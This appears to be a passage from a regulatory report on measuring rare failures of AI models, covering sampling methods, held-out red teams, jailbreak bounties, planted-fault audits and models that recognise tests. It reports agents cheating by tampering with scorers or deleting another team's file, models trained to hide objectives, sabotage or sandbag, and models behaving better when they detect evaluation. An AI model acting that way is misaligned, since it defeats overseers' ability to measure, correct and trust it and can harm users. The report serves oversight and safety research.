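In all these experiments, the deployment was at most about a thousand times larger than the test. One day's 100 million conversations would be 100,000 times larger than a test of 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, because the extra distance is small on a logarithmic scale, but checking this was too expensive for them.

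### Rare kinds of prompt missing from the test

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on real prompts. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose for its large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts, and the forecast for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

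They trace the method's errors to two assumptions. The line must stay straight up to the size of the deployment, and the test must include the kinds of prompt that will score highest in use. A random sample can miss those prompts. Suppose a jailbreak phrase appears in one of every 100,000 conversations with the assistant and works half the time. It would cause 500 failures a day, five times the developer's limit, but a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary prompts, and the line would forecast only the failures that ordinary prompts cause.

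A larger sample would help with this problem, because 300,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of including the jailbreak phrase at least once. Fitting a better curve would not solve it, because the scores of ordinary prompts may provide no information about the jailbreak.

Other errors can push the forecast in either direction. The forecast is too low if the true relationship bends upwards and too high if it bends downwards. Random variation in the ten highest scores also makes it slightly too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum also ran the forecast on a larger set of toxic or flagged prompts with one small model, always for a deployment ten times the size of the test. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The result for the eleven models is strong evidence that the forecast can fail on real prompts,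 but because the error changes with the size of the test, a regulator could not correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that small tests forecast its rare failures more accurately. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, used the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusted the model's weights to reduce the forecast error. In their main language experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against it, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with a factor of less than six when the model was simply trained to leak less.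 On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training can make a model's failures easier to forecast without making them rarer. The method normally includes a constraint that lets training lower risk scores but not directly raise them. In one run without it, the forecast improved greatly, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from 11% to over 50%. With the constraint, that probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new prompts of the kinds they had trained on. It may make known kinds of attack more predictable, but there is no evidence yet that it does so for unknown ones.

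### Reweighting a biased sample

Importance sampling lets testers observe rare failures instead of extrapolating to them. Suppose that one in every 1,000 conversations with the assistant is about chemistry, that the assistant gives prohibited help in one of every 2,000 of those, and that it never does so elsewhere. Its failure rate is then one in 2 million, and a random test of 200,000 conversations would probably find no failures. The tester instead draws half the sample from conversations about chemistry, and weights each conversation by its topic's share of real traffic divided by the topic's share of the test.

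| Topic | Share of real traffic | Share of test | Weight | Conversations tested | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 100,000 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the 0.1 weighted failures by 200,000 conversations gives the correct rate of one in 2 million. A random test would need 100 million conversations to produce 50 failures.

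In general, if *P*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in real use and *Q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is the sum of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over the test inputs that fail, divided by the total number of test inputs. On average, this equals the true rate if every input that can cause a failure has some chance of being tested.

But the estimate is not an upper bound. If one of the 100,000 other conversations had failed, the estimate would have risen from 0.5 to about 10.5 in a million. By the rule of three, 100,000 conversations without a failure show only that the failure rate in the rest of the traffic is below about 30 in a million. To support the developer's claim with 95% confidence, the tester would still need millions of ordinary conversations, or a good independent reason to believe that failures are concentrated in chemistry.

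### Rates down to one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024) began the study of such methods for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They gave several types of random token sequences to three tiny models of one to four layers, and estimated how often each model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain random sampling would usually not produce the event even once.

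Both importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely. The first raises the probability of individual tokens that push the model towards the target. The second takes a guided random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time. The second method did better on the larger models.

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding a failing input. It records the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) for a random sample of inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the rare output. Their better version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This works only if the two parts are close to independent,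 which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. It is easy to calculate how often a given code should occur, but infeasible to find an input that produces it. A secret trigger phrase would be similarly hard to find.

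In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models and rates. They found that importance sampling often produced an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs because the search had found nothing. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. Their method splits a very rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion could become nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and moves the threshold closer to the target. The estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation but varied more between targets.

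The best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method usually did best. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method, activation extrapolation, did best because it erred on the high side. A regulator would usually prefer that kind of error, but would have no guarantee that the estimate for a new model errs the same way. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates before scoring them, and Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those rates in practice.

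All of this work concerns single tokens from models far smaller than any commercial assistant. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general framework for studying rare events in complete answers and describes the field as "still in its infancy".

### Savings that depend on clustered failures

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to larger models and complete answers. They took templates for school maths problems, varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each, and estimated how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got one wrong. Each answer was a majority vote over several attempts, which removes random slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes consistently.

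Failures clustered strongly. In one template, 81% of Gemini's failures involved a single value, 35, which the model often multiplied incorrectly. Kim and colleagues first sampled all versions equally, then shifted towards the values that appeared in failures, and repeated this ten times. They mixed some of the original distribution back in so that no version's weight could dominate the result. For this template, with 16 attempts per vote, random sampling needed 156 times as many tests as their method to reach the same precision. With four attempts per vote, it needed only 1.06 times as many. Across all templates and models, most savings were more than twofold but far below 156-fold.

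Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by exploiting a pattern in the failures, so it helps little when failures are spread widely. Kim and colleagues warn that it may also be less effective when failure is judged on a single answer, which is what an assistant's users see, rather than on a vote. They left out most combinations of model and template with too few failures to estimate a rate. Where a million tests produced no failure, there was nothing to guide importance sampling, and they reported the ordinary exact upper bound of about five failures in a million.

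Importance sampling can also work on a model's answers instead of its prompts, and this could supply the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues need. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They sample answers from this version, then weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Their estimates were similar to those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They estimated an elicitation probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

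Their results also show that an estimate for one prompt can depend heavily on its wording. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a low estimate based on a single wording.

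Angell and colleagues then used the reworded requests to forecast the worst results on prompts they had held back, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every held-back request was very similar to some of those used for the forecasts. This is much easier than forecasting the effect of an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

The method requires the model's weights and a suitable unsafe version of the model, which someone has to build. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no unsafe version. It samples only from the original model and periodically shifts sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The paper reports that this was more efficient and reliable than random sampling on safety-related tasks.

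### Bounds that can only refute a claim

None of these estimates is guaranteed to hold whatever the model does. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully, but not an upper one. The method treats all possible answers to the prompt as a tree in which each branch is a choice of the next token. The model assigns a probability to every branch, so the exact probability of any answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. A program explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds to get the lower bound.

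In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a computation budget of 1,000 tokens. Random sampling found no harmful answers, which gave a 95% confidence interval from zero to 5.2% for the probability of one. The tree search found harmful answers with a total probability of about four in 10 million. That result would refute, without any statistical uncertainty, a claim that the model answers this request harmfully less than once in 10 million attempts. The refutation would still depend on the grader, which only looked for the names of three chemicals.

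Such a bound can sometimes also refute a claim about all traffic. If a request makes up one in 10,000 conversations and the search shows that the model gives prohibited help in response at least 5% of the time, the overall failure rate is at least five in a million, and the developer's claim is false.

A lower bound on the rate of harmful answers cannot show that a model almost never misbehaves, because the search may have missed other harmful answers. For one request to Phi-4, a search gave a lower bound of less than one in 10^33, while random sampling could exclude only rates above about 26%. Both results are compatible with a safe model and with one that fails on a fifth of attempts. An upper bound would require showing that almost all of the remaining probability leads to harmless answers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^640 possible 128-token answers to one prompt, and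 the claim covers millions of prompts.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor can test the straight line if the developer has enough traffic. The auditor fits the line to 1,000 random prompts, uses it to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a million others, and compares the forecast with the highest probability measured. This takes a lot of compute, but the auditor can stop sampling early on prompts that are clearly not among the highest. A good match supports the line as far as one prompt in a million, and extending it further remains an assumption. The auditor should also repeat the test on several samples, because a line fitted to ten points can vary a lot between samples.

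The elicitation probabilities are easier to verify, because the auditor can rerun the highest-scoring prompts many times. Angell and colleagues did this for the rewordings with the highest estimates, and harmful answers appeared about as often as predicted.

To use importance sampling, an auditor would need the real frequency of each kind of input, which only the developer's traffic records can supply. If chemistry makes up one in 500 conversations instead of one in 1,000, the estimate in the example doubles. The weights should average about one over the whole test, as they do in the example, and a different average suggests a mistake. To check whether the test could support the claim at all, the auditor divides the largest weight by the number of tests. In the example this gives about ten in a million, so a single unexpected failure would put the estimate far above the limit.

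It is harder to establish whether failures really cluster. The auditor can reserve part of the test for randomly chosen conversations, and a failure there would show that the assumed pattern is incomplete. But finding no failures there proves no more than finding none in any other random test of that size. Activation extrapolation is even harder to check, because an auditor can compare its estimates with actual rates only for outputs common enough to count.

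Nobody can confirm in advance that future prompts will resemble past ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can look almost identical by standard statistical measures of overall similarity and still differ by any amount in their highest risk scores. Their method can allow for a limited change, however. If the auditor assumes that high-scoring prompts will be at most ten times as common in use as in the test, the forecast should be for a deployment ten times as large, which for the assistant means a billion conversations a day. A jailbreak that spreads online could easily exceed that limit, and finding out whether one exists requires searching for it.

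## Held-out red teams and what an unsuccessful search shows

A red team needs only one success to prove that a failure exists. If its members get prohibited help from the assistant, they can give the regulator the conversation, and the regulator can send the same messages to the same version and measure how often it gives that help again. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret.

Suppose a team sends the assistant 3 million hostile messages and never gets prohibited help. In a random test of ordinary traffic, the same result would support the developer's claim with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The rule does not work for a red team, because the team's messages do not come from the traffic that the claim covers and are not independent of one another. Someone with a favourite idea will try hundreds of variations on it, and if the idea is wrong, they will probably all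 fail. The assistant may still give prohibited help every time it sees a phrase that nobody on the team thought of.

Even a success gives no failure rate by itself, because the team cannot see how often users enter such an input.

How much an unsuccessful search shows depends on the design of the exercise and on how good the team is at finding real flaws.

### The design of a held-out exercise

A developer that knows which attacks are coming can train its model against them, and the model may then pass even if close variants still work. In a held-out exercise, the developer sees the attacks only after it has fixed the model version. A regulator could organise one as follows:

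1. The developer fixes the version, including its filters and standing instructions, and gives the regulator a digital fingerprint of the files so that nobody can change them unnoticed.
2. The regulator, or a body it appoints, picks the team. A developer would tend to pick people it has worked with before, whose methods may already have shaped the model's training.
3. The team prepares attacks that the developer has not seen. It practises on other companies' models, because the developer could read anything the team typed into its own service.
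4. Before the first attempt, everyone agrees on a budget of hours, messages and computing power, and on a rule for what counts as a success.
5. A referee logs every attempt, including those that the team abandons.
6. When the budget runs out, the team reports everything to the regulator, and only then to the developer.

Once the developer has seen the red team's attacks, they are no longer held out, so the team needs new ones to test a repaired version of the model.

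Whether a red team succeeds can depend on how success is defined. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme for filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a field. To succeed, a participant had to get answers to all ten set questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nobody managed this, but participants extracted some harmful information. The rule in the running example counts any prohibited help as a failure, so the same bounty would have found failures under that rule.

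One report seemed at first to meet the rule, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which let participants receive a little more text after a filter had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues do not count this against the filters, which is reasonable in a study of filters. A regulator judging the whole product would have to count it, so the agreed rule should cover such cases in advance.

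The bounty was only partly held-out, because Anthropic chose whom to invite. The amount of effort is also uncertain. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and estimated from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. A referee who recorded working time would have removed most of that uncertainty.

### Results from contests and bounties

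Contests that count any violation as a success tend to record many violations. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a 2025 contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models and eventually got every targeted kind of violation from every model. Attackers succeeded on 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours with a single attempt, depending on the model, and on close to 100% with ten attempts for most models.

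Gray Swan finished a similar contest in November 2026 and gives the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December. Bounties with stricter rules produce far fewer successful attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report several rounds of attacks on successive versions of Anthropic's filters. They counted a flaw as serious if one method got answers to more than five of eight set questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

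| Exercise | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 agent contest (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*) | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Totals listed with the November 2026 contest (Gray Swan) | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% |
| Older Anthropic filters (Cunningham and colleagues) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0019% |
| Filter that reads question and answer together (Cunningham and colleagues) | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0009% |
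| Two-stage version of that filter (Cunningham and colleagues) | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0009% |

The rates in the last column differ by a factor of up to about 4,000, but much of the difference arises because organisers defined success differently. None of the rates is an estimate of how often ordinary users would see a failure. Even comparisons within one programme can be weak. The second Anthropic filter had about half as many serious flaws per attempt as the older ones. But if the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would split the 15 flaws at least this favourably to the second about a quarter of the time.

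The totals that Gray Swan lists with its November contest also show why one person's failure to find anything means little. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke a model even once, though together they did so more than 157,000 times. The other three quarters found nothing. Some of them may have tried only briefly, but a regulator who had hired one of them would have received a report of no failures.

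A bounty programme can miss flaws too. No participant in the bounty for Anthropic's two-stage filter found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A regulator who had seen only the bounty's 569,000 attempts could have wrongly concluded that no such jailbreak existed.

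Hours of failed searching can still support a limited claim. If each hour has the same chance of success, the rule of three applies to hours instead of conversations. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's final system without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives 95% confidence that similar attackers would need at least 570 hours on average to find one. On the older filters, the four universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours, according to the people who found them. Comparing the two figures overstates the new system's advantage, because the 27-hour average leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing. The calculation also assumes that every hour is equally likely to succeed, but a team that has run out of ideas learns little from another week of trying.

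Red teams can also measure an attacker's costs in money. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this took under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while FAR.AI's attacks did not work on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Regulators can compare these prices with what a criminal could afford, which makes them more useful than success rates for judging deliberate misuse. But each price is only an upper limit, since a better attacker might spend less, and the failed attacks don't show that other attacks would also fail.

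Who takes part in a contest and how they are rewarded also affect which failures are found. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was open to the public, partly to bring in people from many backgrounds. Participants tried to produce as many violations as possible from three models. Professional attackers may want to be paid, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the new version of Gray Swan's contest offers $300,000 in prizes. Someone who finds a working exploit worth more to criminals than the prize still has a reason not to report it.

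### Planting faults to test the searchers

A regulator can measure how good a red team is by giving it models with planted faults. A separate group trains a fault into some copies of a model, leaves other copies unchanged, and gives them all to the red team without labels. The share of planted faults that the team finds is an estimate of its detection rate.

An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence that a model lacks a fault when the team is better at finding that kind of fault. Let *d* be the probability that the team finds the fault when the model has it. If the team raises no false alarms, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the fault exists by 1 − *d*. Suppose the regulator initially puts the probability of a fault at 50%. After an unsuccessful search by a team with a 90% detection rate, that probability falls to 9%. With a 22% detection rate, it falls only to 44%, so the regulator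 has learned very little.

Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. It trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% lower bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is about 25%.

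People can take part in such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activations. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and in 42% when another program pooled the findings of many runs. Searching the training data and inspecting the activations were key to success, but outside red teams often can do neither. A different agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours. Because only ten were planted, the lower bound on its detection rate is 39%. People also still had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify the real problems.

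*AuditBench* is a much larger successor. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each one into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 faulty models, and also trained all of these models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the fault. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every set of tools.

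With ordinary chat alone, the agent named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which had a second AI model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals did worse, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that internal access was key, but the agent in *AuditBench* could not search the training data, and the two studies used different faults. It would be risky to conclude from either study that one kind of access is always best.

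The training method mattered more than the tools. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the method that left faults easiest to find and 22.2% for the one that hid them best. A detection rate therefore applies only to faults like the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by short, narrow training may be easier to find than faults that arise during ordinary training. Their agent also knew that every model had a fault to find, which an inspector of a real product would not know.

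Auditors have done better when a model's faults are overt. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor two harmless models and three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company's work. With the help of an automated agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence was lost when it averaged thousands of results. Someone therefore has to read the most suspicious logs as well as the averages. Finding all three saboteurs gives a lower bound of 37% on the detection rate for this kind of fault, which is unusually easy to see.

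A test of a red team needs clean models as well as faulty ones, because a team that flags every model will find every planted fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors looked for models that hid their abilities. After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three clean ones.

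For the assistant in the running example, a regulator might commission 20 faulty copies and 10 clean ones. Some faults should appear in many conversations and others only after a particular phrase, and the group that makes them should use several training methods. If the red team finds 18 of the 20 faulty copies, its detection rate for such faults is at least 72%, with 95% confidence. The regulator should also check the results for each type of fault, because a team that misses only the two faults triggered by a phrase has given little evidence that it can find secret triggers. Someone has to train the 20 faulty copies, so the developer would have to cooperate or give an outside group access to the weights.

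### Estimating unseen flaws from overlap

When two teams search separately, the overlap between their lists of flaws gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose team A finds 30 flaws in the assistant, team B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of A's 30 flaws, or 40%. If B is just as good at finding the flaws that A missed, its 24 flaws are 40% of the total, so the assistant has about 60. Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42, so about 18 remain undiscovered.

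In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws and share *m*, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture, because they use it to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch have marks. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, with each inspector's list as one catch. A common version, Chapman's formula, corrects a bias in small samples:

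*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

The two teams' results give an estimated total of 58.6 flaws, with a standard error of about 8. The 95% range is therefore roughly 42 to 75 flaws. If the total were 42, the teams would have found every flaw.

The method assumes that the two teams detect flaws independently. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) states the same condition for factory inspectors. Red teams rarely satisfy it. They read the same papers and try the same well-known tricks, so they find the same easy flaws and miss the hard ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

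Suppose the assistant has 100 flaws. Each team has a 60% chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 60 hard ones. On average, a team finds 24 easy flaws and 6 hard ones, or 30 in all. The teams have about 14.4 easy flaws and 0.6 hard ones in common, or 15 in all. The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 15 = 60, which is 40 too low. If the assistant also had 1,000 flaws that required a technique unknown to both teams, the estimate would still be 60.

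The formula can also overestimate the total. If A works only on chemistry and B only on fraud, their findings will barely overlap, and the estimate will be enormous. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study that extracted citations by label and by name. Authors need to cite in only one of these ways, so only 21.4% of the citations by label also appeared in the list by name, which inflated the estimated total.

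Language models have no list of separate bugs, so twenty prompts that use the same trick could count as one flaw or twenty. If the referee divides flaws too finely, two teams that found the same weakness will seem to have found different ones, and the estimate will rise. The rule for matching flaws therefore has to be in place before the teams hand in their lists.

A regulator who wants to use the method should choose two teams that search in different ways, give both the whole product to search, and forbid them to share notes. A third team helps because statisticians can use three lists of findings to model some kinds of dependence between the teams. Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using it to estimate what AI agents did when their logs are incomplete.

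If both teams find nothing, Chapman's formula gives a total of zero, however bad the teams are. In that case, only planted faults can show whether the search was any good. Even a perfect count of unseen flaws would not give the failure rate, because eighteen unseen flaws could cause anywhere from zero to thousands of failures a day in the assistant's 100 million conversations.

### Cheating rates in chosen scenarios

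Tests that deliberately put a model in difficult situations have much the same limits as red teams, although their results look like failure rates. One benchmark in Gray Swan's tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or by crossing a boundary to reach a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was still using.

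Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The other 18 models were in between. Every model faced the same scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that they stay out of training data, so the results are good evidence that some models cheat far more readily than others.

But the 0.8% score doesn't measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in real tasks. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to find out whether a model would cheat when it had the chance, and many everyday tasks offer no such chance. The score is also a simple average, so each of the 25 scenarios has 4% of the weight, however often customers encounter it. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. If a customer mainly used the model for that one scenario, the model would cheat in a fifth of those tasks.

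A regulator could convert this score into a rate for ordinary use only by finding out what share of real tasks resemble the test, as with Anthropic's score on harmful requests. If one task in 1,000 does, even a model that cheats on 0.8% of those tasks would cheat at least eight times in a million tasks.

Measured cheating also depends heavily on the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the Cybench hacking exercises and checked all 1,518 runs individually. Without any instruction about cheating, 37.1% of successful runs involved it, compared with 3.4% of successful runs in an earlier study. NIST had reported 0.3%, but that was a share of all logs, including failed attempts. When Kouremetis added strict rules and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. An agent in real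 use may get no such warning, and it may behave worse than in a scenario it recognises as a test.

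## Models that recognise a test

A test result supports a claim about real use only if the model behaves the same way in test conversations as in real ones. A model that can tell them apart might behave well in tests and worse with users. Researchers usually call this ability evaluation awareness, but this report calls it test recognition.

A developer can avoid this problem by sampling conversations that users have already had. But a new version has no users before its release, so the developer has to write or simulate conversations, and the model may notice how these differ from real ones.

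### The effect on the upper bound

Suppose the developer runs 3 million test conversations before release and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in a million. But if the assistant recognises 99% of the tests and never misbehaves in those, 2.97 million of the conversations would have been clean however it behaves with users, so they are not evidence about real use. Only the other 30,000 count, and they give an upper bound of 3/30,000, or one in 10,000.

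In general, if the model recognises a share *r* of *n* clean tests, the bound is 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). At 99% recognition, the developer would need 300 million tests to support its claim. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests is enough. The results can't reveal this problem, because a safe model and an unsafe one that recognises every test both produce a clean record.

This calculation assumes that the assistant is equally likely to recognise a test however risky the input is, so that the 30,000 unrecognised conversations have the same mix of risks as real traffic. That may be wrong, because a blunt request for a bomb recipe probably looks more like a test than a request for help with a letter does. Suppose the assistant recognises 99.99% of the test conversations in which it would otherwise fail. The test then provides only as much evidence as 300 unrecognised conversations,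 and the bound rises to one in 100. If risky tests are harder to recognise than harmless ones, the bound is lower than one in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that recognition prevents all misbehaviour. If it only halves the failure rate, the bound can be no worse than one in 500,000, even if the assistant recognises every test. A regulator therefore needs to know how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

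### Measuring recognition

The most direct way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether the transcript comes from one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the likely motive was to get something done or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

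They summarise the results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, but they used different transcripts, so the scores are not directly comparable.

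The choice of transcripts can distort such scores. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, all six models judged real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be less test-like than real conversations with other models. A developer could therefore change the score by choosing which model's conversations represent real use. The method also relies on models answering honestly, and Li and colleagues did not test whether they do.

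A model can recognise nearly every test and still have an AUROC below 1, if most of its mistakes are taking real conversations for tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used three measures of whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They asked the model to classify conversations, and they checked its written reasoning both for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it pursues unwanted aims) and for any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it.

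| Source of conversations | GPT-5.2 calls it a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests built from real traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting flawed scoring | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
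| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The 99% in the example is therefore realistic for conventional tests. GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise them mostly by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

A model's written reasoning reveals only part of what it recognises. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*. A regulator who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that models were recognising tests less often.

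Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can look for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. When Anthropic examined its Claude Mythos Preview model, it found that the model recognised a test without saying so in 6.5% of cases, and said so in 0.8%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites these figures in arguing that outside evaluators need to see activations too. Apollo Research tests models for deception, so it would benefit from such access.

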